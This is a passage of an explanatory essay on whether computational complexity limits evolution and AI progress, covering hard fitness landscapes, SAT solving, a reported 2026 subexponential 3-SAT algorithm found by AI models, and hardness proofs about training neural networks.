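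Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, gives a three-gene example of what epistasis can do. Suppose a population starts with variants a, b and c, which can mutate to A, B and C. The following fitness values are invented, but they have the pattern he describes:

| | with c | with C |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| A and b | 0.95 | 1.06 |
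| a and B | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| A and B | 1.20 | 1.10 |

The best genome, ABc, is only two mutations away from abc, but either mutation alone lowers fitness to 0.95. The population can still reach ABc by a longer route in which each of the four steps raises fitness: it gains C (1.02), then A (1.06), then B (1.10), and finally loses C (1.20). If abC had a fitness of 0.98 instead of 1.02, the first step would lower fitness. abc would then be a local peak, and a population that moves only uphill would be stuck there.

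### When even the nearest peak is out of reach

Artem Kaznatcheev, a computer scientist, showed that detours like the one above can become so long that a population doesn't reach a nearby peak in any realistic time. Biologists have usually assumed that it gets there fairly quickly and then stays. Kaznatcheev used a standard model in which each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own variant and on those of *K* other genes. With *K* = 2, there are landscapes and starting points from which the number of steps in every uphill path to a peak grows exponentially with the number of genes. If the path doubled in length with every ten genes, for instance, a genome of 1,000 genes would need about 10^30 steps, so the population would keep getting fitter without ever reaching the peak.

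A fitness landscape can be hard to climb even if it has a single peak and a short path to it from everywhere. Kaznatcheev describes one with *n* genes where fewer than *n* steps would always be enough, but a population that takes uphill steps at random needs a number that grows roughly like e^(*n*^(1/3)). Ignoring constants, that is about 22,000 steps for 1,000 genes and 10^43 for a million, so the result matters mainly for very large genomes.

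These results are proven outright, but Kaznatcheev's broadest claim depends on a conjecture. The claim is that no evolutionary process, including one with sex or large mutations, can quickly reach a local peak on every landscape with *K* = 2. The conjecture is that no fast (fixed-power) algorithm exists for the hardest problems in the class PLS ("polynomial local search"). In a PLS problem, the goal is to find any solution that no small change can improve, and a computer can quickly check each solution and its neighbours.

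This conjecture is still open. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (January 2026) noted that most researchers think such an algorithm unlikely. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that October does not provide one, because an algorithm can run faster than every exponential and still slower than every polynomial. A proof of the conjecture would prove that P differs from NP, which nobody has done.

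The other assumptions are that the environment stays the same and that a genome's fitness doesn't depend on which other genomes are common. The theorems show only that hard landscapes exist, and nobody knows how common they are in nature. In 2013 the largest landscape that experimenters had fully mapped covered six mutations. Landscapes are easy when gene interactions are simple enough. If genes interact only in pairs and the network of interactions has no loops, an uphill path for *n* genes takes at most *n*(*n* + 1)/2 steps, or about 500,000 for 1,000 genes. But according to *All ascents exponential*, a network only somewhat more tangled than a chain can make every uphill path exponentially long.

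*Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution* (Kaznatcheev, *Genetics*, 2019) connects hard landscapes to Lenski's fitness curve. If the advantage of the next available mutation halved at every step, after thirty steps it would be a billionth of its original size. That is too small for selection to act on, so the population would effectively be at a peak. On a hard landscape, therefore, the advantages cannot shrink that fast. Kaznatcheev shows that they must instead follow a power law, the pattern associated with unlimited improvement in Lenski's experiment. Fitness could then keep rising indefinitely on a finite landscape without the population ever coming near a peak.

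Lenski's bacteria may be on such a landscape, but the curve is weak evidence that they are. Slower gains in fitter bacteria and competition between lineages are enough to produce a power law without any computational hardness. Lenski and colleagues also note that the first five mutations to spread through one population suggest a smoother landscape than those in other studies, though five mutations are little evidence about thousands of genes. Kaznatcheev's result does mean that we cannot infer from continuing gains, as people often do, that a search is approaching the best design, or even the best design in its neighbourhood.

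### What changes when engineers search

In the three-gene example, an engineer could change A and B together and skip the detour. This works less well when she does not know which changes belong together. A system with 4,000 parts, roughly the number of genes in *E. coli*, has about 8 million pairs of parts and 11 billion sets of three. Trying combinations blindly soon becomes impractical, so she needs some understanding of how the parts interact. If the conjecture about PLS is true, there are also some landscapes where no efficient method can reach a peak. But engineers rarely need a peak, only a design that is better than the last one, and they can choose problems that are easier than the worst case.

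Engineers can also combine designs, which Lenski's bacteria cannot do. Van Hofwegen and colleagues took a strain that had become good at using citrate and used a virus to carry its DNA into ordinary bacteria. The original strain had taken more than 40 days to gain even a weak ability to use citrate, but the recipients were growing well on it after four days. AI developers similarly copy a method that works from one system to another without repeating the search that led to it.

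The results of engineering, like those of bacterial evolution, depend on what is selected. If developers reward only one kind of performance, they can overlook for years an ability that needs only small changes to their current design, and they could then produce it quickly by changing what they reward. Testing directly for an ability helps only if the test can detect its early, weak forms. A developer who judges every new design after a short training run may discard one that starts slowly but would have ended up ahead, just as the daily transfers discarded bacteria that needed several days to start growing on citrate.

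## Satisfiability: a problem hard in the worst case and often easy in practice

Kaznatcheev's theorems show that some fitness landscapes are hard to climb, but nobody knows how common those landscapes are in nature. Computer scientists know more about a problem called satisfiability, because theorists have studied its worst cases for decades while engineers have been solving the cases that come up in their work. Those practical cases are often easy, even though the problem is hard in the worst case.

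Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a set of rules has a solution that obeys them all. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara may come to dinner, under four rules:

- At least one of them comes.
- If Ann comes, Bob comes.
- If Bob comes, Cara comes.
- Ann and Cara do not both come.

If Ann comes, so does Bob, and therefore so does Cara, which breaks the last rule, so Ann has to stay at home. Cara then has to come, since otherwise nobody could, and Bob can either come or stay at home. Two of the eight possible guest lists therefore obey all four rules. If Cara also had to stay at home, no guest list would work.

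In the standard notation, each guest is a variable that is either true or false, and each rule is a clause, a list of variables or their negations joined by "or". "If Ann comes, Bob comes" becomes "not Ann, or Bob". 3-SAT is the version of the problem in which each clause has at most three entries.

The most obvious method is to try every combination. Each additional variable doubles the number of combinations, so *n* variables have 2^*n*, or about 10^30 for a hundred variables. Checking a proposed solution is much easier, since a computer only has to go through the clauses once.

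Many other problems have solutions that are easy to check. *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* (Fortnow, 2022) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Given a list of 300 people, a computer can quickly check all 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying all the groups. The "NP" in "NP-hard" refers to problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P refers to the ones it can also solve quickly. Whether P equals NP is the best-known open question in computer science.

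A computer can translate any problem in NP into 3-SAT by turning the procedure that checks its solutions into clauses. It breaks the procedure into tiny logical operations and gives the result of each operation its own variable. If *z* is the result of "*x* or *y*", for instance, three clauses force *z* to have the right value: "not *x*, or *z*", "not *y*, or *z*" and "*x*, or *y*, or not *z*". A last clause requires the procedure to end in "yes". The resulting formula has a solution exactly when the original problem does, so 3-SAT is NP-hard.

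### Where the easy formulas are

The difficulty of a random formula depends mostly on how many clauses it has per variable. A random clause with three variables rules out one eighth of all combinations of values, so a formula with *n* variables and *m* clauses has on average 2^*n* × (7/8)^*m* solutions. For a hundred variables and two clauses per variable, the average is about 3 × 10^18, and a program finds a solution with little searching. With six clauses per variable, the average is 0.00002, so there is almost never a solution. Contradictions then tend to appear after a few choices, which makes it easier to show that no solution exists.

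The hardest random formulas lie in between, near the ratio of clauses to variables at which solutions typically disappear. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) puts this ratio at about 4.26. Near it, a program can make a long series of choices before it reaches a contradiction.

Formulas from engineering can be far larger and still be easy to solve. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes results that Jussi Rintanen published in 2012 for a program that turns planning tasks into formulas. The formula for one task involving satellites had 19.89 million variables and 69.99 million clauses. The number of possible combinations has about six million digits, but the program found a plan in 14.5 seconds without reversing a choice. A random formula near the threshold can take far longer to solve with only a few hundred variables.

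Real formulas are probably easier to solve because of their structure. Dias and Lima describe a hundred on/off switches in two groups of 50, with no rule connecting the groups. A solver can search each group separately, trying 2 × 2^50 combinations instead of 2^100, or some 500 trillion times fewer. Real formulas rarely split so neatly, but most parts of a circuit or a timetable interact with only a few other parts. In a random formula, any division into two groups leaves a large share of the clauses connecting them.

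People now use satisfiability programs to check circuits and software, design products and settle some mathematical problems. But the programs still take exponential time on some formulas that arise in practice, as Vassilevska Williams and Williams (2024) warn in *Some Improved SAT Algorithms*.

### How a solver learns from a dead end

The fastest solvers since the early 2000s have been refinements of branching, in which a program guesses the value of one variable, simplifies the formula, guesses another, and goes back when it reaches a contradiction. A central refinement is conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL. Suppose a larger dinner has these rules among many others:

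- If Dan and Eve both come, Finn comes.
- If Finn comes, Gail comes.
- Eve, Finn and Gail do not all come.

A CDCL solver might proceed as follows:

1. It guesses that Dan comes. It then makes guesses about twenty guests whom these rules do not mention, and finally guesses that Eve comes.
2. It works out the consequences. Dan and Eve bring Finn, and Finn brings Gail, which breaks the third rule.
3. It traces the contradiction back to its causes. Gail came because of Finn, and Finn came because of Dan and Eve. The twenty guesses in between had nothing to do with it.
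4. It adds a new rule, that Dan and Eve do not both come. This follows from the original rules, so adding it cannot remove a solution.
5. It jumps back over the twenty irrelevant guesses to the point where it had only guessed that Dan comes. The new rule immediately tells it that Eve stays at home, and the search continues from there.

A simpler program would undo only its last guess, so it could run into the same contradiction again for every combination of the twenty other guests, up to about a million times. A bacterial population likewise goes on producing harmful mutations because it has no record of them.

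Learning helps most when a few guesses are enough to cause a dead end, because the new rule is then short and excludes many combinations. If it takes forty guesses together to cause a dead end, the new rule excludes only that combination of forty, which helps very little. Dead ends that depend on many guesses are typical of random formulas near the threshold.

### A record that hardly moved

Theorists usually measure an algorithm by the time it needs on the worst formula of a given size. Even simple algorithms can avoid trying all 2^*n* combinations of values. A clause with three variables allows seven of the eight combinations of their values, so a program that branches on whole clauses tries at most about 7^(*n*/3) combinations, or 1.913^*n*.

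Uwe Schöning's 1999 algorithm starts from a random combination, then repeatedly picks a clause that the combination breaks and changes one of that clause's three variables at random. At least one of the three must be wrong, so each change has at least a one-in-three chance of fixing a wrong variable. With two variables per clause, the chance would be at least a half, and the algorithm would probably reach a solution after about *n*² changes. With three, it tends to drift away from the solution, as populations do in the gene-search model of Chatterjee and colleagues. The remedy, similar to the one in that model, is to start again from a new random combination after 3*n* changes, and about (4/3)^*n* restarts are enough.

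*Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a page that tracks the record, traces the best worst-case bounds to a method from 1998. The method goes through the variables in random order and sets each one by a short logical inference if possible, or by a coin toss if not. Its inventors proved a bound of roughly 1.308^*n* for formulas with exactly one solution, and in 2011 Timon Hertli extended it to all formulas. Every improvement since 2005 has been in the fourth decimal place or beyond. In July 2026 the base fell from 1.307031594 to 1.307031578, which lowers the bound on running time for a thousand variables by about 0.001%.

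In 2020 Dominik Scheder and Navid Talebanfard proved that algorithms of this kind could not get much better, but their theorem did not rule out a different method. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi had made a much stronger conjecture in 1999, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It holds that, for some constant *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest formulas. If this is true, researchers could still lower the base, but never below 2^*c*, which is greater than 1.

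### The refutation of October 2026

The hypothesis turned out to be false. According to Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm on 16 October, with no human input and about 14 million tokens (word fragments) of output. OpenAI posted an algorithm that its own model had found independently a day later. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The new bound on the running time, leaving aside a factor that grows only as a fixed power of the formula's size, is

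2^(*O*(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*)))

where *O* hides a constant factor. The exponent is therefore *n* divided by √(log *n*) / log log *n*, apart from that constant. With natural logarithms, this divisor is about 1.4 for a million variables and 2.6 for 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. It grows extremely slowly, but without limit, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for every fixed *c*.

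Dias and Lima explain one form of OpenAI's algorithm with three switches and two rules: switch 1 or switch 2 is on, and switch 2 or switch 3 is on. The aim is to count the settings that obey both rules, and there are five. Because the rules share switch 2, one can't simply count the settings for each rule and multiply. The algorithm treats "on" as 1 and "off" as 0, and replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a mixture:

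(1 − *T*) × switch 2 + *T* × switch 3

At *T* = 0 this is the original rule. At *T* = 1 the second rule depends only on switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two independent parts. Three settings of switches 1 and 2 satisfy the first rule and one setting of switch 3 satisfies the second, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. For any *T* the total is 5 − 2*T*, whose graph is a straight line. An algorithm can use the line's height and slope at *T* = 1, which are 3 and −2, to calculate that its height at *T* = 0 is 5. With more switches, the line becomes a curve, and the algorithm reconstructs it from several values of *T* at which the puzzle almost splits. OpenAI's best bound comes from a different method, which combines small tables of numbers along a network.

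None of this helps anyone solve formulas that arise in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm with the best bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with nearly 40,000 digits. The algorithm in the main text of OpenAI's paper is an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables.

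Other researchers quickly improved on the results, but brought nobody closer to a usable program. Within days, two of them had posted simpler proofs. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that by late November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary proof of 18 pages, for which they used ChatGPT extensively. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates, with help from Claude models, the number of variables at which Anthropic's algorithm would overtake the best older ones. Three days after Anthropic's paper appeared, Majdoddin had reduced his estimate from 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables to 2^(8.6 × 10^9). He also proved, under a simplified model of running time, that a broad class of algorithms containing Anthropic's cannot be faster than the older ones below about 2^6000 variables.

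Researchers had used the hypothesis to show that hundreds of other problems were hard. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of these results survive the refutation with slightly smaller exponents. It replaces the hypothesis with an older, weaker one from 1990, which implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(*n*^*c*) steps for any constant *c* below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms are slower than any such bound for large enough *n*, so the older hypothesis may still be true.

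Some related problems, such as finding the largest group of people in which no two know each other, did become easier in theory. But *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes an obstacle for problems where the chosen items must form a connected network. The natural translation into 3-SAT gives each item a pointer to another, which takes about log *n* variables for each of the *n* items. The formula then has about *n* log *n* variables, and the extra factor of log *n* outweighs the new algorithm's savings.

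P versus NP remains open. According to Computational Complexity, an algorithm that solved every problem in NP in subexponential time would need a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than every fixed power of *n*, and the new algorithms are far from that. Proving that P equals NP would require much more.

### Does complexity limit AI?

Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold, whose arguments came up earlier, both saw computational complexity as a reason to doubt that AI would get far beyond people. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern Branwen reconstructs the reasoning as a series of premises:

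1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are hard in the sense of complexity theory.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger tasks than the others.
4. Solving a slightly larger task brings only a slightly larger reward.
5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.

If the argument's premises were true, each AI would have only small effects, and supposedly all AIs together would too. Gwern accepts the logic but considers every premise doubtful or false.

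Gwern replies to the first premise partly by pointing out that the theorems are about exact answers to the worst inputs, which an agent can often do without. An agent can also choose an easier problem. For example, a warehouse robot with poor vision doesn't need better vision if its owner paints lines on the floor. These points are convincing, and satisfiability illustrates them well. Training a neural network is also hard in the worst case, yet developers do it every day.

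Fortnow observes that problems from nature or industry are seldom the hardest of their kind, but that code designers look for hard ones. An AI that has to break a code cannot choose an easier problem, so it may face something close to the worst case. But nobody has proved that the codes in common use are secure. Many rely on large numbers being hard to split into prime factors, and Fortnow acknowledges that a mathematical breakthrough could make this easy. AI research seems closer to industry than to codebreaking, since no opponent has made it hard and developers can pursue whichever improvement looks most promising.

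Gwern replies to the third premise that complexity theory ignores constant factors. Of two agents facing the same exponential growth, one may run a thousand times faster or buy a million times as much hardware. But extra speed, like a larger workforce, helps very little when growth is truly exponential. With a million times as much computing, a program that takes 1.307^*n* steps can handle only about 52 more variables. So the third premise is right about problems that are exponentially hard for every available method. Large gains on satisfiability came from methods such as clause learning, which avoid most of the search.

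Constant factors can also make a theoretical advance useless. Computer scientists call an algorithm "galactic" if it outperforms other algorithms only on inputs too large to exist, and the new algorithms for 3-SAT are extreme examples.

The fourth premise fails wherever rewards depend on being better than a rival. Gwern compares the chess program Komodo in 2016 with Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Their ratings imply that Komodo would win about 94% of single games and 99.8% of five-game matches. Similarly, if a shipping company spends 97% of its revenue and better planning cuts its costs by 1.5% of revenue, its profit rises by half. The argument is weaker when there is no rival. For example, a slightly better drug helps the patient only a little more, whatever other companies are selling.

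Small advantages can also accumulate, contrary to the fifth premise. An investor who earns 6% a year instead of 5% has about 60% more money after fifty years. Many AIs can also have a large effect together, even if each one is no better than a person. A champion Go player needs fifteen years or more of training, whereas the owner of a trained program can copy it to another computer immediately.

The argument needs all of its premises, so Gwern's reply to the first is enough to defeat it. The replies to the last two are about how much difference a given advantage makes. An AI that improved very slowly could still win nearly every chess match and take over the shipping industry. So Gwern gives good reasons to expect large effects from AI that is somewhat better than people, but these reasons do not show how quickly AI will improve.

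### Optiland

If P equalled NP and an algorithm solved NP problems quickly in practice, computers could easily find short proofs, good designs and simple explanations of data, but they could also break nearly all encryption. In 2022 Fortnow suggested that the world was heading for "Optiland", where people get most of the benefits without such an algorithm and encryption stays secure. His evidence included machine translation, the prediction of protein shapes, and programs that solve large scheduling problems. Machine learning had even produced strong play in chess and Go, which P = NP might not have done, because perfect play in such games is probably harder than any problem in NP.

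Machine learning can partly substitute for a fast satisfiability algorithm in one of its main uses. If P = NP, one could find the smallest program that fits a set of data, which would often be a good explanation of the data. Training a neural network finds a program that fits the data fairly well but is usually far from the smallest. Such a program is good enough for translating a sentence or recognizing a face.

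In 2022, Fortnow hoped for an AI system that could fill in the details of his proofs and check them, but he thought it was still a long way off. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, a November 2026 post on Computational Complexity, he admits that he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself in less than five years. He still believes that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI will not come up with on its own, though he has given up predicting what AI will prove next. He also expects that no version of the new 3-SAT algorithm will ever beat CDCL in practice.

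Fortnow ends his post by asking what, apart from breaking codes, people could do if P = NP that they cannot already do by other means. One answer is that a fast algorithm for NP would find a proof of reasonable length whenever one existed, while current AI finds some proofs and misses others, and nobody can tell in advance which. But many practical tasks do not need such a guarantee, and for those Fortnow seems to be right that P = NP would add little.

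Theoretical progress on satisfiability has been a poor guide to practical progress. From 2005 to the summer of 2026, the best worst-case bound for 3-SAT hardly changed, while engineers kept improving solvers. The bound then fell further in one month than it had in the previous two decades, but this did not make real formulas any faster to solve.

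## Training neural networks: proofs of hardness and success in practice

Theory and practice differ as sharply for neural networks, the basis of today's leading AI systems, as they do for satisfiability. A neural network turns numbers into other numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph into the probability that the photograph shows a cat. It consists of nodes, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the total. Training is a search for weights that make the network's outputs match a set of examples. The design space is every possible combination of weights, and a large network has billions of weights.

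### Small steps downhill

Developers carry out this search with gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose a model with a single weight *w* predicts a taxi fare as *w* times the distance, and the only example is a 2-kilometre trip that cost 6 euros. The squared error is (2*w* − 6)², which is zero at *w* = 3. Its slope is 8*w* − 24. At each step, gradient descent multiplies the slope by a small number, the step size, and subtracts the result from *w*. With a step size of 0.05 and a start at *w* = 1, the search goes as follows:

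| Steps taken | *w* | Squared error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 16.00 | −16.00 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 5.76 | −9.60 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 2.07 | −5.76 |
| 3 | 2.57 | 0.75 | −3.46 |

Each step removes 40% of the remaining distance to 3, so *w* is about 2.99 after ten steps. With a step size of 0.3, the first step would overshoot to 5.8, and each later step would land further from 3.

Back-propagation calculates the slope of a neural network's error with respect to every weight at once, using a few times the computation needed to run the network. But these slopes describe the error only near the current weights, so gradient descent, which follows them downhill, can end in a local minimum where the error is far above the lowest possible.

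### A network with three nodes

By the late 1980s, back-propagation had made neural networks popular again, but it was slow. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest asked whether a better algorithm could avoid this slowness. Their network has *n* inputs, each 0 or 1, which feed two hidden nodes, and these feed an output node. Each node outputs +1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is above a threshold and −1 otherwise. Given a list of examples labelled + or −, the problem is to decide whether any weights and thresholds give the right output for all of them. Blum and Rivest proved that this is NP-complete, even when there are only about as many examples as inputs.

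The proof turns another NP-complete problem, set splitting, into a training problem. Suppose a school wants to divide its pupils between two classes so that no clique of friends ends up entirely in one class. Each pupil gets one input of the network, and the examples are:

- for each pupil, a − example in which only that pupil's input is 1
- for each clique, a + example in which exactly its members' inputs are 1
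- a + example in which every input is 0.

Six more examples, which use three extra inputs, in effect force the network to output + only when both hidden nodes do. So for each pupil's − example, at least one hidden node must output −, and the school can put the pupil in that node's class.

This never puts a whole clique in one class. A node accepts the all-zero example only if its threshold is below zero, and it rejects a pupil's example only if the pupil's weight is no higher than that threshold. If it rejected every member of a clique, their weights would add up to less than the threshold, and it would wrongly reject the clique's + example too. Conversely, any valid division of the pupils gives weights that fit all the examples. A fast training algorithm would therefore solve the school's problem quickly for any pattern of friendships.

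The theorem implies that, unless P equals NP, every training algorithm is slow on some sets of examples. Photographs and sentences may be nothing like these sets, so the theorem does not show how hard it is to train on typical data. Stronger results have the same limitation. Stephen Judd had already proved that training can be hard even if the network only has to get two thirds of the examples right, but he used specially constructed networks. *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete* (Abrahamsen et al.) shows that getting the total error below a given limit is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which is probably harder than any problem in NP.

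Blum and Rivest also found that a larger model can make a hard training problem easy. They considered a network that outputs + when its two hidden nodes disagree. Training this network is also NP-complete if inputs can take three values. The nodes disagree when one node's weighted sum is above its threshold and the other's is below, so the product of the two differences between sum and threshold is negative. Multiplied out, this product contains only the original inputs and products of two inputs. A single node that receives all of these can therefore fit the same examples, and linear programming, a standard method, finds its weights quickly. For 100 inputs, this node needs about 5,000 weights instead of 200.

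### Why extra weights help

Extra weights help gradient descent for a similar reason. Nodes in modern networks often output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose one such node should output 1 when its input is 1, but its weight starts at −1. Its output is 0 and stays 0 if the weight changes slightly, so the slope is zero and training is stuck. Now suppose the network adds up the outputs of 20 such nodes, which start with random weights. Training is stuck from the start only if all 20 weights are negative, and the chance of that is about one in a million. Otherwise, gradient descent can adjust the positive weights until the outputs add up to 1.

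In 2018 Simon Du and colleagues proved a theorem about such overparameterized networks, which have many more weights than they need to fit their examples. The network has one layer of these nodes, with random starting weights, and adds their outputs with fixed random signs. The theorem assumes that the examples are vectors of equal magnitude and that none is a multiple of another. If the layer is wide enough and the steps are small enough, gradient descent will very probably bring the squared error on the examples as close to zero as desired. As in the taxi example, each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining error.

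The proof works because each weight in a very wide network has to change only slightly. The output then changes almost in proportion to the changes in the weights, so the error surface behaves like a single bowl. This does not contradict Blum and Rivest, who allowed only two hidden nodes. Their nodes also jump from −1 to +1, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and would give gradient descent no direction to move in.

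This theorem explains only part of why training works. The required width grows as the sixth power of the number of examples, so a thousand examples would need roughly 10^18 nodes. Later proofs of this kind need far fewer, but they still assume that the hidden nodes hardly change. In practice, much of networks' success seems to come from hidden nodes that change a great deal and learn to detect useful patterns. The theorem also holds whatever the labels are. A wide enough network could fit photographs labelled by coin toss, but it would be useless on new photographs. When a network trained on correct labels succeeds on new photographs, that success must therefore depend on regularities in the data.

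### A proof about learning human behaviour

The most ambitious hardness proof is about human behaviour. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues that creating human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the resources required become infeasibly large as situations become more complex. The proof assumes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

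Ingenia can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution *D*. Each sample consists of a situation *s*, written as a string of up to *n* bits, and something a person might do in it. Let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ the set of human-like ones in situation *s*. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than a given limit, for which

probability that *A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

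The fraction is the chance that a random guess is human-like. The margin ε(*n*) can be tiny, provided it shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of *n*. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like in any situation, so guessing succeeds 1% of the time. If situations are *n* = 100 bits long and the margin is 1/*n*², a program that succeeds 1.01% of the time is good enough. Ingenia also needs only a similarly small chance of finding such a program.

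van Rooij and colleagues prove that no method can do this in polynomial time, given standard assumptions in complexity theory. They call this the Ingenia Theorem. The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which a computer receives samples that each consist of a string *x* and a single bit *y*. Either some efficient program below a certain length always predicts *y* from *x*, or no program below that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The computer has to find out which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable. Encryption gives an idea of why. If a cipher with a secret key produces *y* from *x*, a short program containing the key predicts every bit, but to anyone without the key the bits look random.

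The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a fast method for Ingenia's problem exists.
2. Give it samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each *x* as a situation and each *y* as a behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh samples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly does better than a coin toss, a perfect program must exist. If not, there is almost certainly none.
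5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So no fast method for Ingenia's problem exists.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks human-like until someone tests it rigorously. They apply this to language and reasoning as well as to cognition as a whole. Nor do they think engineers could build a mind piece by piece, because a feasible way of making the pieces and putting them together would be a feasible way of making the whole.

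### Guerzhoy's reply

Two months after the article appeared, Guerzhoy (2024) pointed out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that *D* changes meaning during the argument. At first it is the distribution of human behaviour, but in step 2 of the proof it is any distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw samples. A method that learns human behaviour may fail on encrypted bits, in which case step 4 does not work.

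If *D* can be any such distribution, the proof shows only that some rules are easy to follow but hard to learn from examples, which theorists have known since the 1980s. If *D* has to be human behaviour, there is no proof. Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The same argument would imply that nobody can train a network to classify these photographs, but researchers did so in 2012. It would even apply to telling bright images from dark ones, which only takes averaging the pixels.

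van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower bound on the real difficulty, because they gave Ingenia perfect data and other advantages. Guerzhoy answers that they also made her task harder in one respect, by requiring her method to work on data unlike anything people produce.

To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that this particular behaviour is hard to learn. It might include hard cases, since people can carry out algorithms such as encryption. But people usually need pen and paper for this, and the task may become learnable if the data include the written steps. If the data leave out a secret key, neither a machine nor a human observer can learn to predict the result. A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others, because a learner with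 a suitable bias may succeed where blind search fails.

Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij considers it significant that the proof covers only distributions a computer can sample efficiently. But a computer can efficiently produce gibberish and encrypted text, so this restriction does not answer the objection. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest later repeated that the Sun will die before machine learning produces AGI, without addressing the change in what *D* means. They do accept that AI may mimic people on well-defined tasks. This concession matters a lot for takeoff, because AI that did many of the tasks in AI research could speed up progress whether or not it resembled a human mind.

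Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the claim that the theorem covers human behaviour. Language models also clearly pass Ingenia's test on ordinary text. If a model chooses among 100,000 word fragments and 100 of them would be natural continuations, guessing succeeds 0.1% of the time, and current models do far better. This success cannot refute the theorem itself, which concerns what happens as *n* grows without limit. But van Rooij and colleagues also apply the theorem to existing systems, which they say fail even its low standard.

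In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Guerzhoy considers the broader claim that no physical process can feasibly produce beings with human-level language. Since evolution did produce them, he reasons that anyone who makes this claim must believe either that P equals NP or that an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. He finds P = NP easier to believe. Observation selection effects make the unlikely event less absurd than it sounds, and Kosoy's hard module depends on such an event. But most people would have a simpler reason to reject the claim, since they have no evidence that evolution's search was exponentially hard.

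### All possible patterns and the ones we meet

Blum and Rivest's proof covers all possible sets of examples, and the Ingenia Theorem covers all distributions that a computer can sample efficiently. A small example shows how much difference it makes to include every case. Suppose a learner has to predict a yes-or-no answer from three yes-or-no inputs. There are eight possible combinations of inputs and 2^8, or 256, possible rules. After the learner has seen the answers for seven combinations, two rules remain, and they disagree about the eighth. If all 256 rules are equally likely, no learner can predict the eighth answer better than a coin toss. But if the answer has matched the first input all seven times, most people would expect it to match again, and in a world where simple rules are common they would usually be right.

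Practical networks have such preferences built in. A convolutional network, the kind that succeeded on ImageNet, applies the same small pattern detectors everywhere in an image. A detector for a patch of 3 by 3 pixels has nine weights, while connecting every pixel of a 224-by-224 image to every node in a layer of the same size would take about 2.5 billion. Reusing detectors works because an edge or an eye looks much the same wherever it appears. If someone scrambled the pixels of every photograph in the same way, the images would contain just as much information, but reusing detectors would no longer help.

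Structure alone does not make data learnable. Encrypted text comes from a short program, so it is highly structured, but a learner without the key cannot use that structure. Guerzhoy acknowledges that nobody has proved that human behaviour is learnable. The evidence that much of it is learnable comes from training networks and seeing that they work.

### Beyond the training data

A network that does well on its training examples may still fail on new examples of the same kind, so developers set some examples aside for testing. Success on these shows that the network has found a real regularity, but it may not be the one the developers had in mind. Suppose they train a network to add two numbers of up to three digits each. There are a million such pairs, and the network correctly adds all 10,000 that were set aside. It may have learned to carry digits, or a method that works only for up to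 three digits. Either method would pass the test, but only the first would work on ten-digit numbers.

Guerzhoy finds that many sceptical arguments about language models come down to a similar question about what training can find. Yann LeCun, for example, has argued that AI needs an internal model of how the world works and that language models lack one. A large enough network could contain such a model, since networks can approximate a very wide range of functions. It is still disputed whether training on a feasible amount of text would find it.

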